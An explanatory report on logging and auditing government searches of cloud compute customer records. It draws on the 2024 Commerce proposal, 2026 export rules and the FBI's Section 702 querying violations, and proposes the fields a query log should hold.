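# Auditing and logging government queries of compute customer records

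## Compute customer records and how officials could reach them

A compute customer record is the file a cloud provider keeps on someone who rents its computing power. It holds the customer's identity and ownership, payment details, the network addresses the customer logs in from, and the amount of computing used. Providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google have always kept some version of this record for billing. Since 2021 the U.S. government has been working on rules that would make providers collect more information, verify it and in some cases pass it on, because foreign hackers rent American servers to launch attacks and people who don't own the chips to train a large AI model have to rent them.

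Some investigators will want to search such records because they would find them useful. A query is a search of a stored collection by name, account number or any other filter. The usual ways to hold searchers accountable are a log of every query, a written reason, sometimes a supervisor's approval, a later audit of the log, review by outsiders and published counts. The best evidence on how well these work comes from the surveillance program under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which collects emails and phone calls.

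### What a record gives away

A compute customer record can reveal sensitive information, even though most of it looks routine. The ownership entry can expose who is behind a shell company. The payment history shows roughly how much money an AI developer can spend, since computing is often its largest expense. Login addresses and times show where its engineers work and when they are busy.

Usage figures are probably the most sensitive part of these records, because anyone can use them to estimate how much computation went into a training run. Suppose a bill lists 10,000 chips running continuously for 60 days, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the chips reach 40 percent of that peak, a common assumption for large runs, the total is 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds, or about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A competitor who had that figure, and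 the date on which usage dropped off, could make a fair guess at how large the coming model was and how soon it would be released. An official could make the same guess and trade stocks on it. The estimate can be wrong, because a company may use the same chips to serve an existing model to its customers. Billing records also contain none of the model itself.

### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The most detailed official plan for collecting these records is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It covers "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. The proposal is based on two executive orders. Order 13984, of January 2021, directed Commerce to make providers verify who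 their foreign customers are. Order 14110, of October 2023, added reports on foreigners who train large AI models on American infrastructure and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. It would collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the locations where the customer will use the service. It would also record the IP addresses used to access or administer the account, with the date and time of each access. A corporate customer would have to name its beneficial owners, defined as anyone who holds at least 25 percent of it or exercises substantial control over it.

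The duty to verify applies only to foreign customers, but a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everybody. In its explanation of the rule, Commerce therefore expects providers to collect the minimum data from all prospective customers. The proposed text does not require providers to securely delete the data on accounts that turn out to be wholly American, though Commerce asked for comments on whether it should.

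Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closes or last uses the account. Commerce chose that period so that law enforcement could still get the information if an account came under suspicion, and the rule's stated purposes include "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records".

Every year, a provider would certify to Commerce that its program met the standard and describe how it verifies identities and detects malicious activity. It would also report the number of its customers, the number and locations of its foreign beneficial owners, a list of its foreign resellers, and details of every foreign account whose holder it had failed to verify. Commerce estimated the number of affected companies at between 25 and 1,837, depending on how many resellers count.

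The AI training reports go much further. A provider would have 15 days to report any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, counting from the transaction or from the moment the provider learned of it. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. The report would repeat the customer's identifying details, down to the credit card number and the access log, and add:

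- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and completion dates
- the model of chip doing most of the work
- the arrangements for protecting the trained model from theft, and any security incident in the past four years that exposed its weights or source code

Commerce could then request more information about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have another 15 days to respond.

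Commerce could require any provider to hand over a copy of its written program within ten days. It could also assess a provider's compliance when and how it chose, request an audit of the provider's procedures, and review particular transactions. Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if its program against abuse was good enough, and would consider voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in the provider's favor. An exempt provider would still have to file the training reports. The base maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

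The proposal places far fewer restrictions on officials than on providers. Providers must protect the records with encryption or something similar and keep out employees who have no need to know. They must also keep the records from third parties, except where access is "otherwise consistent with this subpart or lawful", which leaves room for any lawful government demand. The proposed sections on collection, reporting and inspection do not require Commerce to log who opens a training report, record why, or restrict which officials may search the reports it collects. The only audits in the proposal are of providers. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without authority, but looking up a company out of curiosity is not disclosure.

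### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the training reports and the reseller checks. He did not revoke Order 13984, which he had signed on the last full day of his first term, so the older half of the proposal kept its legal basis. However, no final rule seems to have been issued, and without one, American providers have no general duty to run the identification programs that Commerce described.

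Customer checks have instead returned through export controls, which for years had a large gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which Commerce concluded that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in a third country. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have brought such rentals under export control law, but the Senate did not pass it. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register made "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" a condition for certain chip exports to China, requiring the buyer to screen out unauthorized remote users.

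The broadest measure so far, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An overseas data center now needs a license if it uses advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from those places. In a press release titled *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's official term for AI, the bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on physical shipments by renting computing power.

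Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across a data center or a group of linked ones. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a small number for an AI developer. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, and Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

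This is narrower than the 2024 proposal. It covers data centers abroad, focuses mainly on who owns their customers, and has no general scheme for identifying every foreign renter of an American server. Still, a data center has to build a file on its customers to establish who owns them. The export regulations have long required parties to a covered transaction to keep their records for five years and produce them when Commerce asks, and the new ownership files will probably fall under that duty. So compute customer records of a sort are accumulating now, whatever happens to the 2024 proposal.

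### Who holds the records

Officials can reach a compute customer record by searching a government copy or, if the provider has the only copy, by demanding it from the provider. The 2024 proposal would have used both methods, leaving ordinary customer files with providers and sending training reports, the most commercially sensitive records, to Commerce's own systems.

When an agency holds the records, someone with a login can search them with a few keystrokes, and no one outside the agency learns of the search. Any safeguard has to be part of the agency's own software and routines, and it has to work even if the people enforcing it share an office with the person searching.

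When the provider holds the records, an official has to send the company a demand for them. A company lawyer reads the demand and can object if it is too broad, challenge it in court, or include it in a published count, although a nondisclosure order may forbid the company to tell the customer. There are four main kinds of demand. A subpoena is a written order to hand over records or to testify, which a prosecutor, a grand jury or an agency with the statutory power can usually issue without asking a judge first. A court order for customer records requires a judge to find specific facts that give reason to believe the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, or good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and investigators generally need one to read stored messages and files. A national security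 letter is a demand for limited kinds of customer records that the FBI and a few other agencies can issue on a senior official's signature, without a judge.

Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators need only a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, session times, network addresses and means of payment from a company that offers computing services to the public. These items make up most of the customer information listed in Commerce's 2024 proposal. Investigators would generally need a court order to get ownership files and detailed usage figures. A rule that makes providers collect more therefore also increases what investigators can get without going to a judge.

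Even if providers keep the records and officials must demand them, the agency still needs to log queries of the records it receives. A provider sees the demand it answers but not what happens to the records afterward. Once its reply is in an agency database, other officials may be able to search it for other purposes, subject only to the agency's internal controls.

### Section 702 and why it serves as evidence

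Section 702, a law enacted in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies collect the phone calls, emails and other internet messages of foreigners outside the United States, and compels American communications and cloud companies to help. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the surveillance as programmatic, meaning that a court approves the rules for up to a year at a time and the agencies then choose their targets without a separate order for each. The agencies may not target Americans, but when an American emails or calls a target, they collect that communication too, without a warrant.

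Four agencies may query the collected data: the National Security Agency, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI. The FBI works under extra restrictions because it also investigates ordinary crime in the United States. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write the procedures for targeting, handling and querying. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which mostly sits in secret, decides whether those procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) audits the FBI's queries and reports violations to the court. Congressional committees also receive reports.

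Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress did not renew it. Collection continues under a transition clause that keeps existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Lawmakers and their aides have said that the FISC approved a one-year certification in March 2026, which carries the program to March 2027. Until then, the old law still governs what the agencies do under that certification, the court keeps its oversight, and the query rules should also hold. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk contempt. In 2008 the court decided that it could still enforce directives issued under an expired predecessor of Section 702, which had a similar transition clause. After March 2027, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable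 cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

The March order was still secret in late June, though the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the administration in April to publish it within 15 days.

Congress is now arguing over renewing Section 702. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), on the news site anoni.net, the heads of the intelligence community and the Justice Department wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore the law. The quickest route would be the annual defense authorization bill, but as of 18 November it was undecided whether that bill would include renewal. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing to renew the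 law before the newly elected Congress arrives. The timing matters because the incoming Democratic majority would probably insist on reforms, as Baratta (2026) pointed out in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. The main reform in dispute is requiring a warrant for searches that use an American's name or other identifier. Of two bills before the outgoing Congress, S. 3893 would add this requirement and H.R. 8035 would extend the law unchanged.

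Section 702 is a communications program and has little to do with cloud billing. The main reason to use it as evidence about business records is that few other government databases have such a detailed public record of how they were searched and audited. Officials have run a very large number of searches through the Section 702 collection under written rules, auditors have checked those searches, and the government has published much of what they found, including the FBI's many violations. Readers can see which safeguards were in place when violations occurred, and what happened after Congress and the FBI changed them.

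The government justifies both Section 702 collection and the 2024 proposal as ways to gather information on foreigners, but both also take in Americans. Section 702 does so because Americans talk to foreigners, and the proposal would do so because a provider would have to question every customer to find out who is foreign. The two also cover some of the same companies. Goitein (2026), a critic of Section 702 at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that the 2024 reform act let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of American businesses. The act's wider definition includes service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, a description that fits data centers.

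Compute customer records differ greatly from intercepted messages, though. Private messages have stronger constitutional protection than business records, which the courts have long treated as information the customer chose to share with the company. But a training schedule can be worth a great deal of money to the wrong reader, which is true of few intercepted emails. Compute customer records would also draw far fewer searches, from a smaller group of officials, which makes more thorough checks practical. An agency that runs a few hundred queries a year could have somebody read every one, which the FBI could never do because it runs too many.

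## How FBI searches of Section 702 data broke the rules

For several years after Section 702 became law, NSD found few serious problems in its audits. From about 2016 it found more and more noncompliant queries, and by 2021 the violations included searches on protesters, campaign donors and members of Congress. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, gives the fullest history. Congress ordered the review in RISAA, the 2024 act that reformed Section 702. The FISC's opinions add detail on individual cases, though the government blacks out many passages before publishing them.

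### Misreading the query standard

A query has to pass three tests. The person running it must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find some, and must choose terms that don't retrieve much else. Until 2024 the FBI could also search for evidence of a crime. Government lawyers described the three tests to the FISC, but for years the FBI's written procedures for Section 702 required only that a query be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

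Many FBI employees overlooked the need for specific facts and used the data for routine vetting, checking names for anything damaging without a reason to think they would find it. One official who handled limited background checks ran more than 120 queries on people including applicants to the FBI's Citizens Academy, a community outreach program, according to *FBI Under Fire for “Widespread” Spying on Americans*, the advocacy group ACLJ's account of the court's November 2020 opinion. Searches also covered repair workers who needed to enter a field office, people who wanted to report tips, and crime victims.

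From at least late 2016 to early 2020, an FBI unit regularly searched Section 702 data for people named in homicide reports, including victims, their next of kin and witnesses. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021), the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) saw no reasonable basis to expect that such searches would turn up foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The FBI replied that searching for a murder victim was likely to retrieve evidence of a crime simply because the person was a murder victim.

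The FBI used similar reasoning about the protests of 2020. On 19 June that year, an employee ran a batch query on 133 people arrested in connection with the unrest, without knowing of any specific link between them and terrorism. The FBI argued that an arrest was enough, since the police must have had reason to believe that the person had committed an offense. The court rejected both arguments. In a third set of searches, an analyst ran 656 queries on people in the United States who might have been of interest to a party that the published order does not name. The court called that a closer case but accepted NSD's view that the queries broke the rules.

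The inspector general includes the searches about the protest arrests in a history of Section 702 violations, but the court's order says the employee searched data collected under other parts of FISA. Those parts cover surveillance and searches of individual targets, each approved by a court, as well as demands for business records. The government had told the court that the query standard was practically the same for all this data. So the FBI's loose reading of the standard also affected searches of business records, which resemble compute customer records more closely than intercepted emails do.

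Several other searches touched on politics. FBI employees ran queries on members of Congress and on people suspected of involvement in the breach of the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General says these queries lacked the specific facts the standard requires. The court's April 2022 opinion describes an employee who ran 13 queries on January 6 suspects to see whether they had foreign ties. An analyst ran 23,132 queries to look for foreign influence, but had no sign of it connected to any of the search terms.

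A query can also break the rules because its terms are too broad. In June 2022 an analyst searched for a U.S. senator and a state senator by their last names, as Hickey (2023) reported on the legal site Lawfare. A search by last name can also bring up the messages of other people who share it. The FBI said in a statement carried by Mammoth Times that the search on the U.S. senator had a proper purpose, a foreign threat, but was not reasonably tailored and lacked the approval that FBI policy required. It called a search on a state judge unjustified. That judge had complained to the FBI about alleged civil rights violations by a local police chief, according to *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023), an article by the privacy group EPIC.

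The violations stemmed partly from a disagreement between the FBI and NSD over the query standard, as well as from poor training. When NSD objected to clear violations, the FBI sometimes insisted that the queries were proper, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court believed that this position came from management. In 2018 the court had already said that the FBI and NSD lacked a common understanding of the standard. Three years later it found the government still "of two minds" and the FBI's reading "unreasonably lenient". NSD had meanwhile told the court informally that future violation reports would leave out any dissent from the FBI, which would have made the disagreement harder for the judges to see.

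### Multiplying one mistake

FBI staff did much of the searching in a system called DIVS, which let them search many databases at once. Its batch function accepted a list of search terms and ran them all under one justification. An employee who misjudged that justification could commit thousands of violations in one action.

In August 2019 the FBI searched Section 702 data for about 16,000 people and gave the same reason for all of them. NSD concluded that only seven had ties that could justify a search. The FBI defended every query, and the court called its position "unsupportable". In another case, an analyst ran batch queries on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but that gives little reason to suspect each donor.

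The FBI had also run searches in bulk before these cases. On one day in December 2017, it ran 6,800 queries using Social Security numbers, according to The Daily Beast's report on the court's 2018 opinion.

Batch queries make the violation counts hard to interpret. A single decision may have caused all of the nearly 16,000 noncompliant queries in the 16,000-person search, so a yearly total is a poor measure of how many employees misunderstood the rules. It better reflects how many people the FBI searched for without good reason, although someone with several phone numbers or email addresses may be counted more than once.

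### Searching by default

Some employees broke the rules without knowing they were searching Section 702 data. Until mid-2021, DIVS and the FBI's main system for this data included it in every search unless the user opted out. Someone who wanted to check ordinary case files but forgot to change the setting also searched intercepted communications. NSD found a significant number of such violations.

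Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the FBI's designers chose this setting so that employees would be less likely to miss information about an attack or another threat. That worry was reasonable after 2001, but the setting made the most sensitive data the easiest to search by accident. The FBI reversed the setting in the two systems in June and August 2021. Users then had to choose to include Section 702 data, and the software could remind those who hadn't.

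A 2018 law required the FBI to get the FISC's permission before reading the results of a search for an American in an ordinary criminal investigation, if the search was not meant to find foreign intelligence. The FBI never asked for that permission, but in 2019 and 2020 NSD reported numerous searches that required it. The Washington Post cited 40 such queries, made for investigations into health-care fraud, organized crime, gangs and domestic terrorism, and said that NSD had found similar violations at seven field offices.

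The FBI's software treated every query as a search for foreign intelligence unless the user changed the setting. For March to May 2021, the FBI reported more than 1,055,000 queries on U.S. persons and another 976,000 on people it presumed to be U.S. persons. It told the court that none had been solely for evidence of a crime. The court said this "strains credulity", since the FBI is a law enforcement agency as well as an intelligence agency. The court thought the FBI was much more likely failing to count such searches, partly because of the default setting and partly because the FBI took such a broad view of what might produce foreign intelligence. The zero probably shows only that very few users changed the setting.

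### Searching without a written reason

Before 2019, an FBI employee could search for an American in the Section 702 data without writing down why. The other three agencies with access already required an explanation. Without one, the FBI's auditors had less information to judge whether a query had met the standard. Having to write an explanation might also have led employees to reconsider some searches.

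When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018, it required the agencies to keep a record of every U.S. person search term. The FBI proposed to record all search terms together, without noting which ones identified Americans. *Summary*, a Lawfare article by Benger, Chertoff and colleagues (2019), describes how the government defended this proposal. The government argued that the law didn't require separate records, and that Congress had already excused the FBI from publishing a count of such searches because of its technical limitations. It also warned that staff would have to research people's nationality before searching, which would take time from investigations and discourage searches. The court answered that mixing Americans' records with everyone else's would defeat the purpose of keeping them, and that it could not set aside a statute because following it was inconvenient.

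On 18 October 2018, the court ruled that the FBI's record-keeping broke the law and that its procedures, as staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Employees had run a large number of unjustified queries on Americans without having to document a reason, and the court saw a serious risk that the FBI would keep reading private messages on arbitrary grounds. The judges objected to the FBI's handling of the data, not to the program as a whole. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, the court approved most of what the government had submitted.

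The government appealed. In July 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review upheld the ruling on record-keeping but did not decide whether the lack of written reasons was also unlawful. The Fourth Amendment finding therefore comes only from the lower court's opinion.

The FISC's preferred remedy came from outside lawyers it had appointed to advise on the case, who suggested that FBI staff write down why a search was likely to succeed before reading the results. The court expected this to be quick and said that completing one sentence would often be enough. From 2019 the FBI's systems hid any Section 702 content that a U.S. person query had found until the user gave a justification, but the user could pick one from a list, such as that the person was the subject of an investigation. In September 2021 the court doubted that a choice from a list amounted to a written statement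 of facts. That fall the FBI began requiring users to explain each search in their own words.

### Labeling Americans as foreigners

With the new prompts, the system hid the results and asked for a reason only if the user said the search term identified a U.S. person. If the user wrongly answered no for an American's name or number, the search went through without these protections.

NSD found more than 60,000 mislabeled queries in 2021. Over 90 percent, or at least 54,000, were undermarks, which label an American as a foreigner. Many came from large batch jobs, in which one wrong label could apply to a long list of people. The opposite mistake, labeling a foreigner as an American, does little harm to privacy, though it makes the FBI's count of U.S. person queries less accurate. In 2022 and 2023, most of the labeling errors NSD found were of this kind.

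Labeling is hard because a phone number or email address doesn't show its owner's nationality. The FBI's procedures contain presumptions for people whose status is unknown, but an employee still has to apply them. In 2018 the government warned the court that busy staff might rely on personal knowledge and fill the FBI's systems with unreliable labels. The figures for 2021 suggest that the warning was fair, but the court still had good reason to require labels, because auditors couldn't easily pick out searches on Americans without them.

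### How the violations came to light

Nearly all of the known cases reached the court through NSD. Its lawyers review some of the FBI's queries, and the court's rules require them to report every violation they find. The court then discusses the worst cases in its opinions, and the government later publishes edited versions of those opinions. The table shows how long this took for four sets of searches.

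| Whom the FBI searched for | Date of the searches | Government told the court | Details became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| People named in homicide reports | Late 2016 to early 2020 | By May 2021 | 2023 |
| About 16,000 people | August 2019 | 25 November 2019 | By September 2020 |
| 133 people arrested during unrest | 19 June 2020 | 26 April 2021 | 2023 |
| A U.S. senator and a state senator | June 2022 | By April 2023 | July 2023 |

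The quickest of these reports took about three months, and the one on the protest arrests took ten. The public did not learn of that case for about three years, and by then Congress was already debating whether to renew the law.

Some of the delay came from the dispute over the query standard. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) summarizes an earlier inspector general's report, which found that poor communication between FBI lawyers and NSD had substantially delayed reports to the court. They also disagreed about which facts were important enough to report. The FBI thought it had to report only facts that would have changed the court's decision, but the correct test was whether they could have influenced it. Even after efforts to agree on the query standard, the FBI kept asking to search for potential informants whom it had no reason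 to suspect of anything.

The timing of some reports also drew suspicion. According to emptywheel's *The Latest Stinky 702 Opinion Bodes Poorly for the Next One* (2020), a post on a national security blog, the court didn't hear about violations from June and July 2019 until September. By then the appeal had ended, and the government was submitting its next annual request for approval. The dates suggest that someone may have held the reports back, but they don't prove it, since ordinary reviews could have taken that long.

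The FBI took even longer to correct the problems than NSD took to find them. NSD had noticed the rise in violations by about 2016, but detailed guidance with examples of proper and improper queries did not appear until November 2021. Lawyers first had to approve large batch queries in June 2021, and employees first had to explain searches in their own words almost three years after the court's 2018 ruling.

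The court gave the FBI time to comply. In December 2019 it found that violations still appeared widespread, but it approved the FBI's procedures because the FBI was only starting to require written reasons for queries. In November 2020 it called the problem "more pervasive than was previously believed". It approved the procedures again because most of the newly reported queries came from before the changes and the pandemic had limited audits by the Justice Department's National Security Division. According to ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2020 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, the court also imposed new reporting duties and promised to keep watching closely.

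In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and warned that if they continued, it might be unable to approve the procedures. It gave the government until 1 November to submit clearer rules or explain why it couldn't, and to describe how it would make the FBI follow the standard.

The court's opinion of April 2023 was more favorable. The court found reason to believe that the FBI was "doing a better job" of applying the standard, and noted that the government had reported no new violations as large as the earlier ones. It added that NSD could examine only a fraction of the FBI's queries, so serious violations might have gone unnoticed. The same caution applies to the whole period, because the known cases are only those that auditors found in the records they checked, and a filter tool in the FBI's main system ran searches that nobody tracked.

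### The government's explanation

The government says most violations came from confusion and few, if any, from malice. NSD attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard, and the default settings led people to search data they did not mean to search. The Washington Post's report on the 2020 opinion said nobody had used the information from the improper criminal searches in a criminal or civil case. Even the search on campaign donors had a stated security purpose.

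That account fits most of the published evidence. The FBI openly defended its searches to NSD, which people who knew they were doing wrong would probably not have done. But confusion is a weaker excuse for the later cases. By 2021, both NSD and the court had told the FBI more than once that a general suspicion was not enough, and its managers still argued otherwise. The 2018 opinion also mentioned signs of "indifference" to the standard, which is different from failing to understand it. An auditor who has only a search term and a reason chosen from a menu would struggle to tell an honest mistake from an abuse.

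### Reforms from 2019 to 2024

The FBI, the Justice Department and Congress made the following changes, most of them in response to the court or to NSD's audits:

- **2019:** FBI systems start asking users to label U.S. person terms and give a reason before they read Section 702 content.
- **August 2020:** Attorney General William Barr authorizes an Office of Internal Auditing at the FBI, which the bureau's director announces in October.
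- **April 2021:** Attorney General Merrick Garland orders the FBI to fix systemic errors and produce a detailed plan for its internal audits.
- **June 2021:** DIVS stops searching Section 702 data by default, and the FBI's main system follows in August.
- **June 2021:** An FBI attorney must approve any batch job of 100 or more queries in advance.
- **Fall 2021:** Users must explain each U.S. person query in their own words before they see the results.
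- **November 2021:** NSD, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issue detailed guidance with examples.
- **2022:** The FBI makes a three-part online course an annual condition of access to the data.
- **March 2022:** Searches on politicians and journalists need the deputy director's approval, and those on religious figures need an attorney's.
- **June 2023:** The FBI introduces escalating penalties for employees who repeatedly break the rules through negligence.
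- **September 2023:** Users must write their reason before running a U.S. person query, and attorneys must approve all batch jobs.
- **September 2023:** The FBI removes access to FISA data from DIVS.
- **October 2023:** Leaders of FBI field offices must meet at least twice a year to review compliance.
- **March 2024:** The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence add the approval rules to the FBI's querying procedures, which the FISC approves in April.
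- **April 2024:** RISAA writes many of these measures into law and bans most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.
- **April 2024:** RISAA also requires approval before a U.S. person query, except in emergencies, and a Justice Department audit within 180 days.

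## What a query log must capture, and access that escapes it

Justice Department auditors found most of the FBI's known violations by reading the bureau's records of its searches. They could judge only the searches that left a record, and only by the details it contained. In August 2024, the department learned that a tool in the FBI's main system for Section 702 data had been running searches without leaving the records an audit needs.

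### The fields of a log entry

Since RISAA, the FBI has had to keep a record of each U.S. person query that includes the search term, the date, the person who ran the query and a written statement of the facts behind it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes similar duties at the other three agencies with access, which must all record every search term that identifies an American. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center must attach a statement of facts to each such term. At the National Security Agency (NSA), the general counsel's office must approve the term before anyone uses it to search the content of messages.

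Any of the four fields can be filled in too vaguely to be useful. The log should record the search term exactly as the user entered it, with every filter and date range, because a search for "Smith" is much broader than a search for "Smith" in Boston last week. A batch query needs a separate entry for each term. If the log had contained only one line for the 2019 search on about 16,000 people, auditors could not have worked out that only seven of them had ties that might justify the search.

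The log should record the date and time of each query, to the second. FBI staff must now write their reason before they search, and an auditor can confirm that they did only by comparing the time the reason was written with the time of the search. Exact times can also reveal suspicious patterns, such as several searches on one company in the hour before its share price moves.

Each log entry should name one person, whose account nobody else uses. If a program ran the search, perhaps on a schedule or because an official asked an AI system a question, the entry should name both the program and the official responsible for it.

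The statement of facts gives an auditor a claim to check, whether or not it improves the searches themselves. Without it, the auditor has to guess what the user was trying to find.

An auditor of compute customer records would need at least five more fields. One is the approval, with the approver's name and the time. The FBI may skip approval if a search could help prevent a death or serious injury, so this field should also show any exception the user relied on, to distinguish an emergency search from an unauthorized one. A case number lets the auditor open the case file and check whether the facts in the statement were already there when the user searched.

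The other three fields cover what happened after the search. The log should list the records returned, since the collection changes and the same search might return something else a year later. It should separately list the records the user opened, because a search that returns forty companies reveals very little about the thirty-nine whose files the user didn't open. The last field is for exports, which include downloads, printouts and emailed copies.

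Here is an invented entry for a search on a cloud customer, in a system where the Commerce Department keeps ownership files and AI training reports:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Search term | Harrow Lake Robotics, account 48-20117, no filters |
| Date and time | 9 June 2027, 14:32:07 |
| Person | Export enforcement analyst, user 3318 |
| Statement of facts | On 3 June a chip exporter reported that this company's largest shareholder has the same address as a firm barred from buying advanced chips. |
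| Approval | Supervisor, user 1102, 9 June, 14:10:45 |
| Case number | EE-27-0416 |
| Records returned | Ownership file, payment history, training report |
| Records opened | Ownership file for 1 minute, training report for 11 minutes |
| Exports | Training report, saved to a laptop at 14:47:30 |

The first six fields describe a reasonable search. The analyst had specific facts about the company's ownership, and a supervisor approved the search in advance. But the analyst then spent most of the time on the training report, which contains the size and expected completion date of the company's next model, and took a copy. There may be a good explanation, but an auditor with only the four fields required of the FBI would not know to ask for it.

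The log should also include searches that returned nothing and searches the system refused. An official who keeps trying to look up a former employer is a concern even if the system blocks every attempt.

A log of who searched compute customer records should last at least as long as the records themselves, and probably several years longer. The court did not hear about many of the FBI's searches for people named in homicide reports until years after the searches took place. If the FBI had deleted its search records after two years, most of those searches would have been impossible to trace.

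A detailed log is itself sensitive, though. Anyone who reads the entry above learns that the government suspects Harrow Lake's largest shareholder. A full log amounts to a list of the companies under investigation, with the reasons, and a foreign intelligence service might want it more than the customer records. Few people should have access to it, and the system should record each time one of them reads it.

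### What counts as a query

Software logs an action only if someone has programmed it to. Its designers usually follow a legal definition of a query, so that definition determines which actions are logged.

The statute behind Section 702 defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications of or about Americans from the collected data. This definition plainly covers typing a name into a search box. It is less clear whether it covers clicking a name in a menu, since the user has not typed a term, or hiding some of the messages already on the screen, since the system may not have retrieved anything new.

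The same doubts arise with compute customer records. An official could end up looking at a particular company's file without entering its name. They could sort all customers by the number of chips they rent and read the top line, click on the busiest data center on a map, or set an alert for any customer whose usage doubles in a week.

A rule for logging queries of compute customer records should treat the use of a filter as a query. A log could also add an entry whenever a customer's record appears on someone's screen, however the user reached it. This would produce many more entries, most of them uninteresting, but auditors could skip those, and they have no way to recover an entry that was never logged.

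Some searches should be exempt from the query standard but still be logged. The Section 702 procedures exempt certain searches that have no investigative purpose, such as those an agency runs to comply with a court order or to find material it must preserve for a lawsuit. Requiring these searches to be likely to produce foreign intelligence would make no sense. But they still expose private messages to an employee, and an employee with bad intentions could label a search exempt to avoid questions.

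### The FBI's filter tool

The Advanced Filter Function, a feature of the FBI's main system for Section 702 data, showed why the definition matters. According to passages of the court's March 2025 opinion that appear in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), users could choose one FBI case number or one facility (in surveillance law, a phone number, email account or something similar) from a menu or by searching. They could then review the communications of people who had been in contact with a foreign target.

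Suppose the target is a foreign arms dealer whose account holds 4,000 messages. An analyst opens the account and filters it by picking an American machine-parts supplier from a list of everyone who has written to the dealer. The screen then shows only the twelve messages between the two. If the analyst had typed the supplier's name into the ordinary search box, the usual rules for U.S. person queries would have applied, and the query would have gone into the log for auditors to review. With the filter, the analyst could reach the same messages without a label, a written reason, an approval or a log entry.

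Justice Department officials who oversee the FBI learned of the tool in August 2024, four months after RISAA wrote the approval and audit rules into law. They concluded that selecting a person "resulted in queries of raw information" and did more than sort the results of an earlier search. Raw information here means communications from which the FBI has not yet removed or masked details about Americans. The FBI turned the tool off in early 2025.

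By then it was too late to check whether employees' searches had met the query standard, because the government did not have enough records. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a fact sheet that sets out the critics' case, says the FBI did not count or audit these searches, record the reasons for them, or obtain the required approvals. The center concludes that the true number of U.S. person queries in 2024 is unknown and probably unknowable.

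Nobody has shown that FBI employees used the filter to spy on people they had no reason to suspect. They may have had good grounds for most of the searches, since each began with a foreign target whose communications the FBI was allowed to hold. But that is a guess, which a simple log of who applied which filter, and when, would have made unnecessary. Lawyers could then have argued over whether a filter was a query, and auditors could have reviewed the old entries once that was settled.

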